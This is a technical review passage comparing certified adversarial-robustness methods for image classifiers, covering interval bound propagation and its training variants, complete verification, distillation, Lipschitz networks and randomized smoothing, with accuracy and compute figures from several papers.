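All the leading methods in this comparison use interval bound propagation, or IBP. Because an l-infinity limit of ε applies to each input number separately, the permitted inputs fill a box. IBP describes the box by a centre c and a half-width r for each number. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the new values are

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

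where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The next operation is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies it to both ends of each interval,

$$l = \max(0,\, c'-r'), \qquad u = \max(0,\, c'+r'),$$

and continues with the centre (l + u)/2 and the half-width (u − l)/2. At the last layer, it computes a lower limit mᵢ on the correct class's score minus the score of each rival class i. If every mᵢ is positive, the network is provably robust at that input. For training, the same limits give a worst-case version of the cross-entropy loss,

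$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

where y is the correct class. No permitted change to the input can produce a higher loss than this.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by 0.1. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin over the only rival class is the first minus the second. The first unit ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0 to 0.4, so IBP puts the margin between 0.4 and 1.2 and proves robustness. The true range is narrower, from 0.6 to 1.0, because the margin equals 2x₂ whenever x₁ ≥ x₂. The loss is 0.37 on the unmodified input and 0.44 in the true worst case, while the IBP bound is 0.51. If the attacker can change each input by 0.2, the IBP lower bound on the margin drops to zero and the proof fails, although the true margin never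 falls below 0.4.

The bound is loose because raising x₁ raises both hidden units, and the two effects cancel in the subtraction. IBP keeps only a separate range for each unit, so it allows the first unit to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which would require x₁ to be low and high at once.

In the simplest case, a network has one positive input x, two hidden units that both equal x, and an output that subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always zero, but if x ranges from c − r to c + r, IBP gives the output a range from −2r to 2r. Mao and colleagues note that such errors grow exponentially with the number of layers in deep networks.

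### How interval training restricts the weights

With two linear layers in a row, W₁ and then W₂, the exact half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. Each entry of W₂W₁ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output. The two formulas agree only if all paths between the same input and output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues measure how close the two are with propagation tightness, the ratio of the exact half-width to the IBP half-width, after replacing the ReLU network with a linear one that matches it locally. The ratio is 1 when IBP is exact and 0 in the subtraction example.

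Minimising the IBP loss therefore favours small weights and discourages cancellation between paths, even where cancellation would help the network tell classes apart. Training can also narrow the intervals by switching units off. A ReLU that stays off for the whole box outputs zero, so it adds no width but also contributes nothing to the classification. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that IBP training systematically deactivates units in this way.

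Training with IBP alone gave CNN7 a clean accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255. For the 2/255 network, IBP certifies 54.22% of the test images and 56.10% withstand attack, so the bounds are tight, with looseness accounting for less than two points. Training removed nearly all the looseness but lowered clean accuracy by 24 points. The looseness of IBP on ordinary networks and the low accuracy of IBP-trained networks thus have the same cause.

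Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the methods with the highest certified accuracy produced networks with the lowest propagation tightness, close to zero for the best networks. At larger radii this pattern was unclear, and all the networks had much higher tightness. Restricting the network less during training therefore helps at small radii, provided that a stronger method than IBP can certify it afterwards.

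### Softer training objectives

CROWN-IBP reduces the restriction by using a tighter bound. It first runs IBP to find a range for every hidden unit. It then encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over that range, a technique called linear relaxation, and works backwards from the output to express the bounds as linear functions of the input. Terms can then cancel, so in the subtraction example the output becomes x − x, which is zero. The training loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

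SABR and MTL-IBP use training losses that are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a separate verification program produces the proofs after training. Both methods begin with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and then brings it back inside the permitted box. SABR draws a small box with a half-width of τε around the point the attack finds, and applies IBP only to that box. With τ = 0.1, the small box has a tenth of the original half-width, so the intervals inside the network are much narrower.

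MTL-IBP keeps the full box but averages the IBP loss with the ordinary adversarial loss at the attacked point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues chose α = 0.01 at radius 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, the method is close to adversarial training with a light penalty on wide intervals, although the IBP loss can be so large that even a weight of 1% has an effect. Reducing α too far continues to raise clean accuracy, but certified accuracy collapses.

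### Completing the proof by branch and bound

Networks trained with these softer losses need a stronger verifier. Mao and colleagues checked six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with IBP, CROWN-IBP and complete verification, which searches for either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows four of these networks, with one column for each training method.

| Share of test images | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
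|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without any change | 67.49% | 67.60% | 77.86% | 78.82% |
| Correct under attack | 56.10% | 57.28% | 65.56% | 67.69% |
| Certified by complete verification | 55.99% | 57.11% | 63.61% | 64.41% |
| Certified by CROWN-IBP bounds | 54.57% | 54.86% | 44.79% | 23.31% |
| Certified by IBP bounds | 54.22% | 49.92% | 12.12% | 0.62% |

Interval bounds certify almost none of the images for the MTL-IBP network, while complete verification certifies nearly two thirds. Compared with IBP training, the softer loss raises clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8 points, but about 64% of the network's proofs need the complete verifier.

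Complete verification is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example takes only one forward pass, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the network's size. The leading programs use branch and bound. They first bound the margin with linear relaxations. If the lower bound is positive, the proof is complete, and if an attack finds a misclassified input, they return it as a counterexample. Otherwise they pick an unstable unit, a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative within the box, and split the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. They repeat these steps on every case that remains open.

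With k unstable units, the search may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a million for 20 units and a trillion for 40. Good bounds settle most cases early, but whether the search finishes still depends largely on the number of unstable units. Mao and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.97% to 1.26% of units are unstable in the IBP network and 1.53% to 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network.

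Adversarially trained networks are much harder to verify than networks with certified training. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images and certified none of them, and therefore list these networks' certified accuracy as approximately zero. The best of these networks at 2/255 still keeps 72.42% accuracy under attack, so the main effect of certified training is to make robustness easier to prove.

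### Tighter bounds often train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and Balunović (2021) compared a number of relaxations and found that training with loose intervals frequently gave higher certified robustness than training with tighter methods, although tighter bounds would be expected to help. They explain this by two properties besides tightness, the relaxation's continuity and sensitivity.

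Training follows the slope of the loss, so a small change in the weights should produce only a small change in the loss. Some tight relaxations violate this. A common rule for the lower line under a ReLU is to use y = x if the unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and y = 0 otherwise. When the range shifts from [−1, 1.01] to [−1.01, 1], the lower limit on the unit's output jumps from −1 to 0. The ends of an IBP interval move continuously with the weights instead. Sensitivity describes how irregular the loss is as the weights vary, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) treats high sensitivity as a sign of more local minima, where training can get stuck.

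Jovanović and Balunović tried modifying existing relaxations and found that improving one of these properties often harmed another. Smoothing the loss is one proposed remedy, but Mao and colleagues still consider intervals the most effective bounds for training. These trade-offs don't affect verification, because it doesn't change the weights, so the best systems train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones.

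The paradox also depends on the radius and the norm. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compared several forms of certified training with adversarial training. The tightest relaxation tested was the convex outer adversarial polytope (COAP). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.3% for COAP, 52.4% for an improved form of IBP and 47.4% for the original form. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 22.5% for COAP and 32.5% for the improved IBP. At an l2 radius of 36/255, COAP reached 55.3% and the original IBP 32.0%. These figures show that looser bounds don't always train better networks, although they measure accuracy under attack and the paradox was first found in certified accuracy.

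### A loss that the data cannot explain

In a comparison by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, none of the certified methods matched adversarial training at 2/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 62.2% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was also about 17 points higher than that of the COAP network. At 8/255, the improved IBP network had slightly higher accuracy under attack than the adversarially trained network (32.5% against 30.2%), but its clean accuracy was about 30 points lower. The gaps are wider than those for SABR and MTL-IBP because the comparison tested older methods on a small residual network.

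One of their synthetic experiments helps separate the effect of the relaxation from that of the data. The two classes lay on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with radii that differed by 20. The attacker could move a point by at most 5 along one of several perpendicular directions. Because the classes were more than twice that distance apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier existed. Yet COAP training had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher on clean inputs and up to 45 percentage points higher on attacked inputs than adversarial training on the same 500 points. The theoretical trade-off arguments rely on overlap between classes, which cannot explain this difference.

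De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of certified training to unstable units, where convex relaxations are loosest. The relaxed region can cross the correct decision boundary even when no permitted input does, and training then penalises a classifier that is already right. In their experiments, a larger radius or a narrower gap between the classes increased both the number of unstable units and the disadvantage. They acknowledge that they couldn't vary the number of unstable units while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

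### Accuracy fronts instead of single settings

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at single settings may reflect the designers' choices more than the methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared whole Pareto fronts. A setting belongs to the front if no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

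They searched automatically over learning rates, training schedules, attack strengths, regularisation and the methods' own parameters, with 300 trials per benchmark in three runs of 100. To save compute, they scored each trial with incomplete bounds. They then ran complete verification on the best settings, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the two ends of each front for CNN7.

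| Benchmark and radius | Method | End with highest clean accuracy: clean / certified | End with highest certified accuracy: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
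| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

The clean accuracy lost for each point of certified accuracy gained varies sharply along a front. At 2/255, a SABR setting between the two ends has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 4.1 points higher and its clean accuracy 1.1 points lower than those of the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy. The MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy gains only another 0.5 points of certified accuracy and loses another 2.9 points of clean accuracy.

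Poor tuning had caused part of the accuracy loss in earlier results. The middle SABR setting beats the one in CTBench by 4.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rises from 30.58% to 42.10% and certified accuracy from 20.96% to 27.42%. Older methods also improved. For IBP, the search favoured a substantial weight on the ordinary loss for unmodified inputs, which later researchers had dropped. CTBench had already found that equal tuning reduced the newer methods' advantage over IBP on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, from about 8% of the remaining certified error to 2.5%.

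Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. A version of IBP published in 2021 had already reached 34.97% certified accuracy, and the best results are 35.74% for MTL-IBP and 35.35% for plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues would not count that 0.39-point gap as significant, because repeated training runs vary by up to half a point. All four methods contribute to the combined front at this radius, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when the designer wants high clean accuracy.

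These scores also overestimate performance on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is usual in the field. To check the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search, tuning on a fifth of the training images and saving the test set for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse than its counterpart, and at 8/255 nearly all the results were worse. They conclude that previous evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks in the second search trained on only the remaining four fifths, less data may explain some of the decline. The front also favours lucky runs, because the search trained each setting only once.

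The methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks trained by different certified methods at 8/255. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they found 5,206 that none of the networks could certify and 2,268 that all six certified. If the failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 766 and 18. Some of the uncertified images may be inherently difficult, but the six methods could also share a weakness because they all rely on interval bounds.

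### Distillation and l-infinity Lipschitz networks

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, February 2026) raised clean accuracy by distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs or internal values. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The student minimises a certified training loss plus a penalty on the squared distance between its features (the values just before the last layer) and the teacher's. The main experiments use CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the attacked and worst-case margins before computing the loss.

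| Benchmark and radius | CC-IBP: clean / certified | With distillation: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

The figures are averages over six runs, and all gains are statistically significant except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, the distilled network performs about as well as the best settings Kaulen and colleagues found. On Tiny ImageNet, it has higher clean accuracy than any point on their fronts, but their MTL-IBP networks have about three points more certified accuracy. The comparison slightly favours Kaulen and colleagues, who report selected single runs and allowed 1,000 seconds per proof instead of 600. De Palma also tuned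 on the evaluation sets.

The students are still less accurate than their teachers. At radius 2/255, one teacher has 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 81.55% and 70.71% for its student. However, the verifier could certify 64.4% of the first 500 test images for the student and only 1.2% for the teacher. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is much further behind, at 55.13% compared with the teacher's 78.16%, so distillation recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy.

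Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better there. If no class score can change by more than the largest change to any single input number, the network is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm. An attacker must then lower the top score and raise its rival, each by half the margin M, so the prediction is certain to hold while

$$\|\delta\|_\infty < M/2.$$

A certificate at 8/255 thus needs a margin of more than 16/255, or about 0.063, and a single forward pass can check it. Ordinary layers rarely have such a bound without severe limits on their weights, but other operations do. Sorting two lists of numbers never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries. A weighted sum also keeps this bound if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. SortNet, which De Palma names as the best-performing network of this kind, combines these two operations.

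De Palma writes that Lipschitz-based methods are well known to be superior on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. Since a different architecture certifies more of the same images, the plateau near 35% comes from ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, or at least from how researchers have trained them so far, rather than from CIFAR-10 itself.

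### The cost of training

Mao and colleagues measure the time for a training step in units of T, the time for one ordinary forward and backward pass. IBP takes 2T because it propagates a lower and an upper limit. CROWN-IBP takes 4T with a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class. Adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M + 1)T. SABR and MTL-IBP need both an attack and interval bounds, so they take (M + 2)T, or 10T with eight attack steps.

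Certified training also needs more epochs, or passes through the training set. Starting at the full radius makes training unstable, so the radius starts at zero and increases gradually during a ramp-up phase. De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained with earlier versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 800 for the ramp-up. Better initialisation and regularisation have since reduced the schedule to about 160 epochs at 2/255, often with 80 for the ramp-up. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers needed only 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. Based on the figures above, 160 epochs with eight attack steps take about as much computation as 1,600 ordinary epochs, while 30 epochs of adversarial training with ten attack steps take about as much as 330.

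Training a single network this way is still practical. On one Nvidia L4 graphics processor, Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in 3.3 hours with IBP and 10 hours with MTL-IBP, compared with 7.8 hours for standard adversarial training. Tuning takes much longer. The search by Kaulen and colleagues took 237 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on Tiny ImageNet, even with faster H100 processors.

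### The cost of verification

Verification can take longer than training. In CTBench, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took 36 hours for the IBP network and 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues report an average of 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP at this radius and 7 seconds for IBP. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP average falls to 12 seconds because fast bounds are enough to certify most of the images that the verifier can prove robust. For ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma needed about four days to train a network and twelve days to verify it.

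Much of this time goes to searches that end without an answer. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total verification time for their ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, or from about 131 to 21 hours per network for a test set of 10,000 images. The shorter limit left the front essentially unchanged, although longer limits still add a little certified accuracy. For SABR, the total fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. On Tiny ImageNet, preserving the fronts required a limit of 250 seconds, which reduced the MTL-IBP total from 208 to 119 hours.

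A shorter time limit reduces the computing time researchers need, but a user who wants a certificate for every new input still has to run the search each time. The search takes an average of 47 seconds on an H100, which is far too slow for most applications that need an immediate answer. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend designing certified training so that verification takes little compute, instead of using longer searches to certify a few more images. With current methods, training this way lowers accuracy. Of the six CIFAR-10 networks that Mao and colleagues verified in three ways at 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy without a search, at 54.86%, and its clean accuracy is 67.60%. The MTL-IBP network is about 11 points more accurate on clean images, but only 23.31% of the test images receive a certificate without a search.

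## Randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Randomized smoothing counts a network's answers on noisy copies of the input. It does not analyse the network's layers, so it avoids the search that complete verification needs. When Cohen and colleagues published their version in 2019, it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

### From votes to a certified radius

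Let f be any classifier, known here as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often for x + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every number in the image. Let p be the probability that f chooses the top class on a noisy copy. If p is above 1/2, the prediction of g cannot change while

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

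Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.977 into about 2.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider an attacker who shifts the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies may now fall where f chooses another class. The proof must hold even for the worst possible classifier with vote share p. They show that this classifier divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. When the centre of the cloud reaches that boundary, half of the copies lie on the wrong side, so the original class no longer has a majority. They also prove that no method can certify a larger l2 radius from the vote shares alone.

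The proof uses nothing about f except its votes, so it applies equally to a convolutional network, a Transformer or a program that the defender can only query remotely. Cohen and colleagues also cite a version of the result in Lipschitz terms. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. Averaging over noise therefore gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, but nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

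1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p, which is at or below the true value with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, insert it into the formula and return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies are necessary because choosing a class and estimating its share from the same votes would bias the estimate upwards.

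Suppose σ is 0.5. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145. With 80,000 votes, the limit is about 0.796 and the radius is 0.41. With 50,200 votes, the limit falls below 1/2, so the program abstains even though the candidate has a majority.

### How many votes a radius needs

The number of votes caps the radius, because even if all n copies agree, the lower limit on p at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n), which is less than 1.

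| Votes, all for one class | Lower limit on p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 |

Going from 1,000 votes to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the cap on the certified radius by only 55%. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The cap applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite.

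Extra votes increase the certified radius much less when the majority is modest. For the image with an 80% majority and σ = 0.5, 1,000 votes certify a radius of about 0.35, compared with 0.41 for 100,000. A defender who needs only small radii can therefore use far fewer passes than the standard procedure.

### The cost of training, predicting and certifying

Randomized smoothing adds little computation to training. Cohen and colleagues add noise to the training images and otherwise train as usual, so each step still takes one forward and one backward pass. The theorem also holds for models trained without noise, but smoothing then certifies few images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of training at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, smoothing correctly classified and certified 63.4% of the images at some positive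 radius with noise in training and 8.4% without it. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

Predicting a label takes a moderate number of passes through the network. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify 100 noisy copies of an image. The program labeled 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, accuracy rose to 69% and abstentions fell to 1%, but each prediction took 15 seconds. The smoothed classifier would have misclassified most of the images on which the 100-copy version abstained. However, an attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the vote almost tied.

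Certification takes the most computation. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, certifying one image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor took 15 seconds for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that rate, the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates more than 1,500 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 images.

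Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the reported accuracies need a small correction. For a reported accuracy of 49% on 500 images, the correction formula gives a lower limit of about 48%. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

### More noise, larger radii and lower accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results with 100,000 votes per image.

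| Dataset | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 0.5 | Certified at l2 1.0 | Certified at l2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| | 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| | 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

The zeros come from the cap on the certified radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, however robust the classifier is. On ImageNet, only the network with σ = 1 certifies any images at a radius of 2. Its certified accuracy is 19% at that radius and 12% at a radius of 3. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and adds only one point of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but it makes certificates at a radius of 1.0 possible.

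The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 28, while the certified radii are mostly below 2. This noise makes single pixels unreliable, so the network has to recognise the object from patterns across many pixels that remain detectable.

Smoothing can also introduce errors when the base classifier is perfect. In the earlier problem, inputs from 0.45 to 0.55 belong to class B and all others to class A. If the base classifier follows these boundaries exactly, the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.05 predicts B only between about 0.453 and 0.547. At σ = 0.07, this region shrinks to about half the width of the original interval. Above σ = 0.074, most noisy copies of even a central input fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier never predicts B.

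Cohen and colleagues use a similar interval to prove that a smoothed classifier can give the same answer everywhere while the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one point. The bound is the best possible for a given vote share, but it can be very loose for a particular classifier. In the example with σ = 0.05, the smoothed classifier's boundary is 0.047 from the centre of class B, but the certified radius there is 0.024, even when the vote share is known exactly.

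Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that shrinking decision regions make accuracy unequal across classes, and that training with noise does not necessarily prevent this. Some classes can therefore lose much more accuracy than the average, which a single figure for clean accuracy does not show.

Smoothing has one accuracy advantage over training with convex relaxations, because it puts no restriction on the weights. Cohen and colleagues compared it with a published small residual network trained by an earlier relaxation method. With the same architecture, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest l2 radii, and with a 110-layer network its certified accuracy was higher at every radius. They attribute the difference to the relaxation training, which regularised the network so strongly that many of its filters became zero.

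### Why l-infinity radii shrink with dimension

Given only the vote shares, Gaussian smoothing can certify exactly the changes inside an l2 ball. As with any l2 certificate, a radius of R covers l-infinity changes only up to R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, because the corners of the cube of permitted changes must lie inside the ball.

A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An l2 radius of 1 therefore covers an l-infinity radius of only 0.66/255, less than one step in a pixel value. Covering an l-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 3.04, and at that radius Cohen and colleagues' networks certify at most 12% of the images.

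The same conversion allows a rough comparison with interval training on CIFAR-10. Certifying an l-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy among these smoothed networks is between 43% and 61%, while MTL-IBP reaches more than 64%. At 8/255, smoothing reaches at most 14%, compared with about 35% for interval training.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for l-infinity. If a noise distribution certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier, its noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so as d increases, the noise eventually hides the image.

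The shrinkage is milder when the extra pixels come from higher resolution. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels before classification halves the standard deviation of independent noise. The defender can therefore double σ, which doubles the certified l2 radius at the same accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Doubling an image's height and width also doubles √d, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. ImageNet results fit this pattern to some extent. At σ = 0.5 and an l2 radius of 1, certified accuracy is 37% on ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

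### Removing the noise before classification

A base classifier trained on noisy images has to remove the noise and recognise the object at once. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) separated these tasks in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, and then through an ordinary pretrained classifier. Together the two networks still map an image to a class, so the theorem applies unchanged, and neither needs new training. Carlini and colleagues reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

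This reduces the loss of accuracy, but every vote takes more computation because each noisy copy must pass through a large diffusion model as well as the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives more recent figures for such a system with BEiT-L, a large vision Transformer, as the classifier. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 51.60% at a radius of 0.5 and 48.19% at 0.75. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 47.62% and 41.12% at the same radii with 2,000 votes. The noise level may explain part of the gap from the 2022 result, since σ = 0.5 is more noise than a radius of 0.5 requires.

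Later methods tried to improve accuracy by changing the noise. The strongest earlier method in Lin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison is UCAN, published in 2025, whose noise can differ across input dimensions. With σ set to 0.5, it reached 58.9% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.1% at 1.0. Uneven noise certifies an ellipsoid, so a single radius describes UCAN's guarantee less well than it describes the guarantee from Cohen and colleagues' method. UCAN took 121.6 seconds per image, about as long as standard smoothing.

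### Stopping the count early

Using a confidence sequence can avoid some of the computation without weakening the guarantee. Its limits hold simultaneously at every stage of the count, so the program can check the votes as they arrive and stop once more votes would hardly change the radius. Repeated checking can invalidate an ordinary confidence limit, which assumes that the number of votes was fixed in advance.

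Lin and colleagues timed a method of this kind that Voráček proposed in 2024. It cut the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10, about eightfold, and from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 on ImageNet, about fivefold. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of standard smoothing at every radius they compared, and each input keeps its own probabilistic guarantee.

The saving depends on how many votes the program would otherwise count. Park and colleagues tested two adaptive methods with a limit of 10,000 votes. On CIFAR-10, the methods still used an average of 5,883 and 7,281 votes.

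### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues replace the passes on noisy images with a calculation. They run the network once and approximate it near the input by a linear function, which turns Gaussian noise on the pixels into approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores. A closed-form rule called the Laplace bridge converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The program draws 100,000 samples from it, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, computes a lower confidence limit from that count, and inserts the limit into Cohen and colleagues' formula. Drawing the samples takes little compute because none of them requires a pass through the network.

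The method took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, which is 494 times faster.

Lin and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower limit on how often the real network predicts the top class under noise, but the confidence limit here applies only to the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that this distribution approaches the one it replaces as the variation in the scores shrinks. However, their bound contains an unspecified constant and omits the error from treating the network as linear, and they don't correct the radius for either.

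Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 0.5, which uses a base network trained without noise, shows the size of the error. The smoothed classifier is correct and certified for 8.4% of the images when real votes are counted, and for 85.4% with Laplace-bridged smoothing. For about 77% of the images, Laplace-bridged smoothing therefore certifies the correct label even though the real network does not give that label a provable majority. At a radius of 1.0, Laplace-bridged smoothing reports 75.2% and real votes give 0%. These certificates cannot follow from the smoothing theorem, and Lin and colleagues offer no separate proof that the single-pass classifier is stable within the reported radii.

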